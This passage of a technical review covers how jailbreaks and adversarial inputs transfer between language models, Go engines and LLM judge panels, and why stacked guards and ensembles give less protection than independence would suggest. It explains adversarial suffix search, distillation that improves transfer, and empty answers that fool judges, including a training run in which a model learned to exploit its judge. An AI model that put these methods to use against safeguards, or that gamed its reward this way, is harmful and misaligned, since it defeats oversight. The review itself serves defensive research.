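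The AUROC also measures whether two models are weak to the same prompts, not how often attacks succeed. A very resistant target could fail on only a handful of prompts and still give a high value if those were the prompts that worked best against the source model.

### Does greater similarity cause more transfer?

A correlation across models could arise because models from one developer share both their representations and their safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to raise similarity through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. They used three pairs of models from different families, training Qwen 2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B.

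Each student trained for one pass on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The team mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that the extra training would not weaken its safeguards. The teacher never received a harmful request. For the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 in every 100 to about 59. The other two scores rose by between 0.10 and 0.12.

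In the first test, the team selected the jailbreaks from the fixed set that were strong on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation for all three pairs. The teacher had not changed, so the rise came from a change in which jailbreaks were strong on the student. These had become a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses.

The second test is closer to what an attacker would do. The team built new suffixes on each student before and after distillation, and those built after distillation always worked better on the teacher.

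Because the researchers changed the training themselves, the experiment is good evidence that distillation increased transfer in these pairs, but weaker evidence that more similar representations were the reason. Distillation also changes a student model's style, how it follows instructions and perhaps how readily it refuses, and any of these could affect an attack. Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues suggest that the two differed because similarity was measured at only one layer.

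A control with a different teacher would help. If a student distilled from Gemma produced better attacks on Gemma but not on Llama, the likely cause would be its greater similarity to Gemma. If its attacks improved on both, distillation might be making the student a better source of attacks in general. The evidence also covers only three pairs and one training recipe, which is little to generalise from. The benefit may also be small against resistant targets, as it was when Meade and colleagues attacked Llama 2's chat model using a distilled copy.

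*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), a later version of the work, reports that jailbreaks asking a model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. It interprets this to mean that ordinary language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. Ability could also explain part of the difference, since a small model that cannot decode a cipher will not give a harmful answer to it, even if its safeguards are weak.

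Pre-training also seems to matter, since the models that Chang and colleagues trained from the same base were more likely to fail on the same jailbreaks. We can't tell from either study how much of the weakness would remain if developers kept similar base models but taught refusal very differently.

### How suffixes suppress refusal

Similarity across thousands of harmless instructions gives little evidence about what happens inside a model when a jailbreak works. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* examines this for one kind of attack. The study uses the refusal direction, which researchers find by averaging a model's internal vectors for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues had already found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it suppresses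 refusals of harmful ones.

The team built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then tried every suffix on the other requests and measured several properties of each combination. One was how closely the request lined up with the refusal direction before the attack. Another was the suffix push, defined as

push = a·v − a′·v,

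where v is the refusal direction, a is the model's internal vector for the request alone, and a′ is its vector for the request with the suffix. A large push means that the suffix has moved the model a long way from refusal. The team also measured how far the suffix moved the internal vector at right angles to v, and how similar in meaning the new request was to the one the suffix was built for.

The suffix push was the most consistent predictor. When the team analyzed it alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. When they analyzed the properties together, the push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's original alignment with refusal had a larger effect. Movement at right angles had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative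 on the other two. Similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

These figures describe transfer between requests on one model, so they mainly concern what makes a suffix universal. The team studied transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen. The push also predicted success for suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to find any significant relationship.

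The prediction may also be circular. The push is measured on the same request and suffix whose result it predicts, and a model that is about to answer a harmful request will usually have moved away from refusal already. The measure describes how successful suffixes work, but it does not explain why the same suffix should push two separately trained models in the same way.

The researchers ran two experiments to test whether changing these properties changes the result. In one, they reworded each request ten ways, expecting wordings further from the refusal direction to be easier to attack. The correlations were in the expected direction but weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, where the correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

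In the other experiment, they changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. Suffixes from the ordinary search succeeded in 552 of 40,000 combinations (1.4%), and those from the best version of the new search succeeded in 855 (2.1%). Favouring movement at right angles raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, but in a smaller test of 2,000 combinations. In both cases the team compared the ordinary search with the best of six settings, which exaggerates the benefit. The highest settings made the suffixes worse. The tests covered only one model, so they do not show that the new suffixes would work better on others.

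Different kinds of jailbreak may have the same internal effect. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery) reports that a direction in a model's activations, extracted from one class of jailbreaks, can be used to reduce the success of other classes with different wording. If refusal training gives each model one main signal for declining a request, many kinds of text might suppress it. Separately trained models would then share a weakness because their developers taught them to refuse in similar ways, even if the signal corresponds to a different direction in each model.

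### Explanations for the cyclic flaw in Go

Go engines are a useful comparison because self-play engines such as KataGo and the vision-transformer engine do not learn from a shared collection of human text or images. Anything they have in common must therefore come from the rules of the game, the network design or the training method. Tseng and colleagues have directly tested only one of these, network design, and found with their vision-transformer engine that the flaw does not depend on convolution.

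Another possibility is that the engines learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, or safe from capture. A network could pass information about safety from stone to stone along the group. On a chain with two ends, the information reaches every stone and stops. On a ring, it could keep travelling round, so that the network counts the same source of safety twice and judges a doomed group to be alive.

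Training could still lead the vision transformer to a faulty local rule that works in almost every ordinary game. The strongest evidence for a faulty rule comes from Tseng and colleagues, who trained an engine against a series of cyclic attacks. It learned to beat the attacks it had met but remained vulnerable to rings with a different inner group. To a human player, these variations are subtle and no harder to defend against.

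This is indirect evidence, because an engine that had memorised particular shapes would behave the same way. A more direct test would use pairs of positions that differ only in whether the group closes into a ring, with its liberties kept as equal as possible. If a local rule is at fault, the engine's estimate should become much less accurate when the ring closes. Researchers could then look inside the network for the calculation that changes.

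Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because an engine's only opponent has the same strengths and blind spots. If the network gives almost no probability to surrounding a ring, its search will rarely explore it and neither side will try it. Rings then survive, the training results make them look safe, and the next version is no more likely to attack them. Two engines that start from different random weights could both learn in this way to treat rings as safe when they aren't.

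The self-play explanation rests mostly on elimination. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution and noted that the vulnerable engines had self-play in common. But those engines also share a type of search, a training target based on who wins, and networks trained by gradient descent, so ruling out convolution still leaves several possible causes besides self-play.

Lack of experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. After the cyclic attack was discovered, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions, and later a few tenths of a percent. In their own training, Tseng's team had the engine play 18% of its games against an adversary. Both training runs included rings in danger, but the resulting engines still lost to new cyclic attacks. Either the examples were too narrow or the networks failed to generalize from them.

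The second possibility points to a broader limitation of deep learning, in which a network fits the cases it has seen without learning the simple principle that connects them. Another of KataGo's mistakes fits this account. The engine gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating an earlier board then prevented it from recapturing. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Giving away the stones would not have helped even without the rule. A theory about rings alone cannot explain this mistake, although self-play could still have contributed to it.

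### An experiment that could isolate self-play

To test whether self-play explains the shared weaknesses, researchers could train several engines with the same network design, search and computing budget, and vary only the opponents. One group would train by ordinary self-play, and another against a varied population that included engines rewarded for finding one another's weaknesses. Each group would need several engines with different starting weights, because a difference between one engine from each group could be due to chance.

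The two groups would probably meet different numbers of endangered rings, so a difference between them could come from either the opponents or the ring positions. The researchers could separate these effects by dividing each group in half and starting some games in one half from the same set of ring positions. If varied opponents reduced the flaw even when the number of ring positions was equal, self-play against a single opponent would be a cause in its own right. If only the ring positions mattered, the problem with self-play would be that it leaves out those positions. If all the groups remained equally vulnerable, a limitation of the networks or the search would be more likely.

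A third group of engines could learn only from human games. The ResTNet engine would not qualify, because its training data included games by convolutional engines. Human players rarely let large rings die, so engines in this group might have the flaw simply because they had seen few examples. They would probably also be weaker, and the researchers would have to adjust the amount of search to bring all the engines to a similar strength before comparing them.

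For the final test, the researchers would train a new adversary against each engine with the same computing budget. Running only the original attack would be misleading, as it was with the vision transformer. They would also hold out some of the rings' inner shapes for testing. An engine that defended those rings as well as the familiar ones would have learned something more general than a list of dangerous positions.

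## How much protection does a mix of different systems give?

A mix of different systems usually gives some protection, but much less than it would if the systems failed independently. In a classic software experiment, a majority vote among three separately written programs failed on about 40 tests per million, compared with 700 for the average program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one test per million. Language models also share many mistakes, and a panel of nine models acting as judges provided about as much evidence as two independent judges. Both results come from ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker can look for inputs on which every system fails.

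### What independence would achieve

Suppose a company puts a separately trained guard in front of a chatbot, so that a harmful answer reaches the user only if both systems fail. Each fails on 5% of inputs. If the failures are independent, so that an attacker who defeats one system is no more likely to defeat the other, both fail on 5% of 5% of inputs, or 0.25%.

If the systems tend to fail on the same inputs, the calculation also needs their correlation, φ. For two systems with the same failure rate, φ is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the systems always fail together. To calculate it, score each system 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't. If p is the failure rate of each system, the covariance of the two scores is P(both fail) − p², and the variance of each score is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives φ, and rearranging gives

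P(both fail) = p² + φp(1 − p).

With p = 5% and φ = 0.4, both systems fail on 2.15% of inputs. The guard still stops more than half of the chatbot's failures, but joint failures are almost nine times as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. A correlation of this size is realistic for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between pairs of models that judge text.

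The problem remains even if both systems improve. If p falls to 0.1% and φ stays at 0.4, there will be about 400 joint failures per million inputs, compared with one if failures were independent. When failures are rare, the second term of the formula is much larger than the first, so the joint failure rate is roughly φp.

Attackers can do more damage than these averages suggest, because they choose the inputs. Even an attacker who tries inputs at random needs only about 47 attempts on average when the joint failure rate is 2.15%, compared with 400 when it is 0.25%, and can then reuse whichever input worked. A guided search should need fewer attempts. An attacker may also be able to put two separate exploits into one input, so the systems don't need to share a weakness. But combined exploits can interfere with each other. In 2023, joining three suffixes made the attack weaker on GPT-4.

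The protection also depends on how the operator combines the systems. If either of two systems can block an answer, the attacker must defeat both, but users will get false alarms from both. If three systems take a majority vote, the attacker only needs to fool two.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output most of them agree on. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

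Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared mistakes.

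The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. For each case, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and any difference counted as a failure. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of one million cases. Given how often each program failed individually, about 126 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. The gap is proportionally larger for three or more programs, which failed together on 704 cases when about 0.5 would be expected. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

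The correlation behind these figures was small. The counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 cases per million, which a correlation (φ) of about 0.02 would produce if every program had the average failure rate. A test with a few thousand cases would probably have missed a correlation this small, yet it accounts for almost all of the joint failures.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The shared faults identified in the first analysis all appeared at both universities, so they did not come from one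 teacher or one group of friends.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students strongly criticized the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the students had programmed casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their specification was short because it let the programmers choose the algorithms. The specification for the latest UCLA experiment was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which gave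 its programmers less freedom to differ.

UCLA researchers also claimed a different result, because they had found very few identical faults in their own programs. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had not tested whether failures coincided. Knight and Leveson say they were puzzled at first that some joint failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the code. They concluded that the failures were linked by what the programs had to calculate for a particular input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults in more detail.

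Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong output only if several programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answer that a system has also failed if it gives no result when someone needs one. The objection has more force where there is a safe default, because then only the failures that go unnoticed are dangerous. Swedish State Railways, for example, used pairs of programs to control signals and switched the lights to red whenever the two disagreed. A chatbot that refuses when its guard raises an alarm works in a similar way.

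The best answer to the critics is a repeat of the experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported on 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the team ran 921,000 cases and again found that failures were not independent. An average program failed on 0.6% of cases and an average group of three on 0.02%. Knight took part in this study, but so did John Kelly, one of the critics.

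Both experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the problem they studied. They do not claim that N-version programming is useless, and voting helped by a factor of about 18 in the first experiment and 30 in the second. However, multiplying the individual failure rates together would not give a reliable estimate of the combined failure rate.

That calculation assumes the systems fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify this assumption when the required failure rate is extremely low. American aviation rules, for example, call for no more than about one critical failure per billion hours of flight, and nobody can run a test long enough to count joint failures that rare.

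### Hard inputs make failures coincide

Systems built by separate teams can have correlated failures simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams don't copy one another or share any particular mistake.

Let θ be the chance that a system built by a given process fails on a particular input. Two systems built separately by that process will both fail on it with probability θ². If p is the average of θ over all inputs, the average joint failure rate is

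P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty pushes joint failures above the rate that independence predicts.

For example, suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and each system fails on 1% of them, while the remaining 10% are hard and each system fails on 41%. Each system's overall failure rate is 5%, as before. The two systems now fail together on 1.69% of inputs instead of 0.25%, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.3, even though their failures on any given input are still independent. An attacker who recognises the hard inputs and sends only those will defeat both systems 16.8% of the time.

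A third system built in the same way would help less than expected. All three would fail on about 0.69% of inputs, compared with 0.0125% if their failures were independent.

A second system gives more protection if it comes from a different process that tends to fail on different inputs. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance. It can be close to zero, or even negative if one system is strong where the other is weak. A difference in code or developer therefore helps only if it makes the systems tend to fail on different inputs.

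### Shared mistakes among language models

Two studies from 2025 measured how similar language models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For pairs of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

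On the larger leaderboard, the average pair of models agreed on 42.3% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 12.7% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the other leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33.3% by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published link between them.

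On the larger leaderboard, pairs of models agreed on their mistakes more often if they shared a developer (by 6.6 percentage points) or a base architecture (by 7.6). Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time if their other characteristics were average, so buying from two companies removes only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for developer, architecture and size.

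This measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often they are wrong together, so it cannot replace φ. It matters most for voting, because votes for the same wrong option can add up to a majority. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer key, since good models will agree on the right option and the leaderboard will mark them all as mistaken. These errors would make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of accurate models, which could produce part of the trend.

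Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy, called CAPA. The adjustment is necessary because two good models agree often simply by both being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

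Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled one from its own predicted probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracy whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both test sets, more accurate models gave more similar answers. Similarity was nearly the same on easy and hard questions, so the trend does not seem to arise because better models get only the hardest questions wrong. The trend was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because their developers used similar data for the tuning.

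These results suggest that using better models may not make a mix safer. More accurate models fail less often, but a larger share of their failures may coincide. However, neither study tested attacks, and two models that give the same wrong answer in a science quiz may still respond differently to a jailbreak.

### What a panel of judges is worth

When one language model grades another, it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

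Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in nine judges that graded written answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is justified, because an accurate model will resemble an accurate judge, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

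A panel of several judges should reduce such biases, but its size overstates the benefit. For k judges with an average correlation φ between their errors, a standard estimate of the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation (φ) of 0.391 between judges, which makes its nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were right on 29% of the test items and wrong on 5.1%, or 51 items. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one item. Just over half of these shared errors came from judges labelling texts as contradictory when they weren't.

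*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open models used as judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family clearly shared more errors than judges from different families, but the full panel of ten was still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

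### Attacks that fool several judges

A panel of judges needs independent errors most when a person is trying to fool it or when developers use it to provide the reward in training. In training, a model that happens to produce an answer its judge wrongly accepts will learn to repeat it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a case when a training run collapsed. The model had learned to give very short answers with no content, and its judge kept marking them correct despite having a reference answer. The team then tried ten such answers on ten judges, using five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

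| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

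The results show that some mixed panels would fail. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted one empty answer 90.9% of the time, and Llama 3 70B accepted it 86.5% of the time. Both judges therefore accepted it on at least 77% of the problems, however their errors were distributed. A third judge would not change a majority vote on those problems, because these two already form a majority.

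Other panels would do better. On competition mathematics, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 28.2% of the empty answers, GPT-4o 3.6% and o1 0.4%. On school arithmetic, Claude accepted only 4.7%, while GPT-4o accepted 21.5% and o1 17.6%. A panel that required all three to agree could have accepted at most 0.4% on competition mathematics and 4.7% on school arithmetic. Such a panel helps because its designers don't have to know in advance which judge will be reliable on which questions. Requiring unanimity would also make the panel reject more correct answers.

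Zhao and colleagues tested a vote among five samples from the same judge, which also had to reason before deciding, but they did not test a mixed panel. The average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the team changed the reasoning and the voting together, the effect of voting alone is unknown.

The same study included two new judges trained with 20,000 extra examples, each an empty opening sentence labelled as a wrong answer. These judges accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the test answers, none of which had appeared in training. The weakness may therefore have been widespread because judges rarely see such answers marked wrong during training. If so, one judge trained on different examples protects a panel more than several trained in the usual way.

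Deliberate attacks on judges give mixed results. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer rates of 50.5% to 62.6% between open judges, but suggests that a committee of different models can still help, probably because models with different architectures make less correlated errors. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026), inputs built on a small open model that handles images and text also raised the scores given by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Raising a score is easier than making a model answer a forbidden request, which may be why this attack transferred when most of the image jailbreaks tested in 2024 did not.

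*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found much less transfer. Its attack adjusted the style of an answer until a particular judge gave it a higher score, and the adjusted answers seldom worked on other judges. A mixed panel should therefore give better protection against an attacker who can practise on only one of its members, though that advantage shrinks if the attacker can submit answers to the full panel and see the results. Nearly all the judges also favoured long answers and italics, so a cruder attack that exploits these shared preferences, rather than one judge's peculiarities, may work on the whole panel.

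### Training systems to fail differently

Developers can also try to create diversity. In 2020 and 2021, researchers designed ensembles of image classifiers (groups of networks that decide together) whose members were meant to have different weaknesses.

One method, *DVERGE* (2020), builds on the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on faint patterns people do not notice. According to *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), the method slightly alters an image, say of a dog, so that one member of the ensemble represents it internally much as it would a cat. The other members then train to label the altered image as a dog. They learn to ignore the patterns that misled the first member, so an attack on that member should be less likely to mislead the rest. Each member takes a turn as the source of altered images for the others.

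*TRS* (2021) works on the networks' gradients instead. It trains each member to reduce its own classification error, as usual, but adds a penalty for every pair of members. The penalty encourages the two networks' gradients to point in different directions and each network to respond smoothly to small changes in the image. Smoothness matters because a network's gradient may otherwise change sharply between the original image and the altered one, so two networks whose gradients differ at the original image could still be fooled by the same attack.

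Low transfer between members does not make the whole ensemble hard to attack. In the earlier linear example, each system had a margin of 1, so an attacker could defeat one system with a shift of 1. To defeat two systems whose vectors are at an angle θ to each other, the attacker shifts the input against both at once, and the shift needs a length of

1 / cos(θ/2).

If the vectors are at right angles, an attack on one system has no effect on the other, so transfer is zero. But a shift only 1.41 times the size needed to defeat one system defeats both. With n systems at right angles to one another, the attacker needs a shift √n times that size, so defeating all nine systems in an ensemble takes three times the shift. If the ensemble decides by majority vote, the attacker needs to defeat only five of the nine, which takes about 2.24 times the shift.

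Real networks are not linear, but the example shows why an ensemble defence needs two tests. The first tries attacks made against one member on the others, to see whether their weaknesses differ. The second optimises an attack against every member at once, to see whether the ensemble is secure. A stronger joint attack could reverse a favourable result from the first test. As with defences for language models, success against old attacks alone would be weak evidence of protection.

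### Which differences reduce transfer?

The evidence is uneven across the five main ways two systems can differ. For architecture, the most direct comparison of ordinary mistakes comes from Goel and colleagues, who examined a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. The instruction-tuned version had CAPA scores of 0.067 with a Llama model and 0.058 with a Mistral model, while a Falcon transformer of the same size scored 0.173 and 0.158 with the same two models.

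Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than data and fine-tuning, partly because the two Falcon models were more similar to each other (0.111) than the Mamba model was to the outside models. But the Mamba model was less than half as similar to the outside models as its transformer counterpart was, which suggests that a new architecture can add some diversity. The comparison covers one family of models, and the two Falcon models may have differed in ways other than architecture.

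The effect of the training method is especially hard to isolate, because changing the method often makes a system more robust as well as different. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that attacks transfer less well when the source and target differ greatly in robustness. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the target is harder to break.

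| What differs | Evidence that it reduces transfer or shared errors | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Almost no reduction for attacks on images. In small language models, repeating pre-training on the same data cut the overlap in reliable jailbreaks from 75.0% to 60.9%. | Whether the reduction holds for large models. The strongest jailbreaks kept about 93% of their effect. |
| Data | Different pre-training data cut the same overlap only slightly further, to 58.7%. Judges trained on empty answers marked wrong almost stopped accepting them. | How much a very different body of text would help. |
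| Architecture | The Mamba model shared fewer ordinary mistakes with outside models. The Go engine with a vision transformer still had the cyclic weakness. | How far a new architecture reduces the transfer of attacks between large language models. |
| Objective | Some image ensembles include lower transfer as a training goal. | How much protection this gives against an attack on every member, and whether it would work for language models or Go engines. |
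| Training method | Models trained with preference optimization mostly resisted suffixes from models trained without it. | Whether the cause is a different weakness or greater robustness. For Go, whether an engine trained without self-play would avoid the cyclic weakness. |
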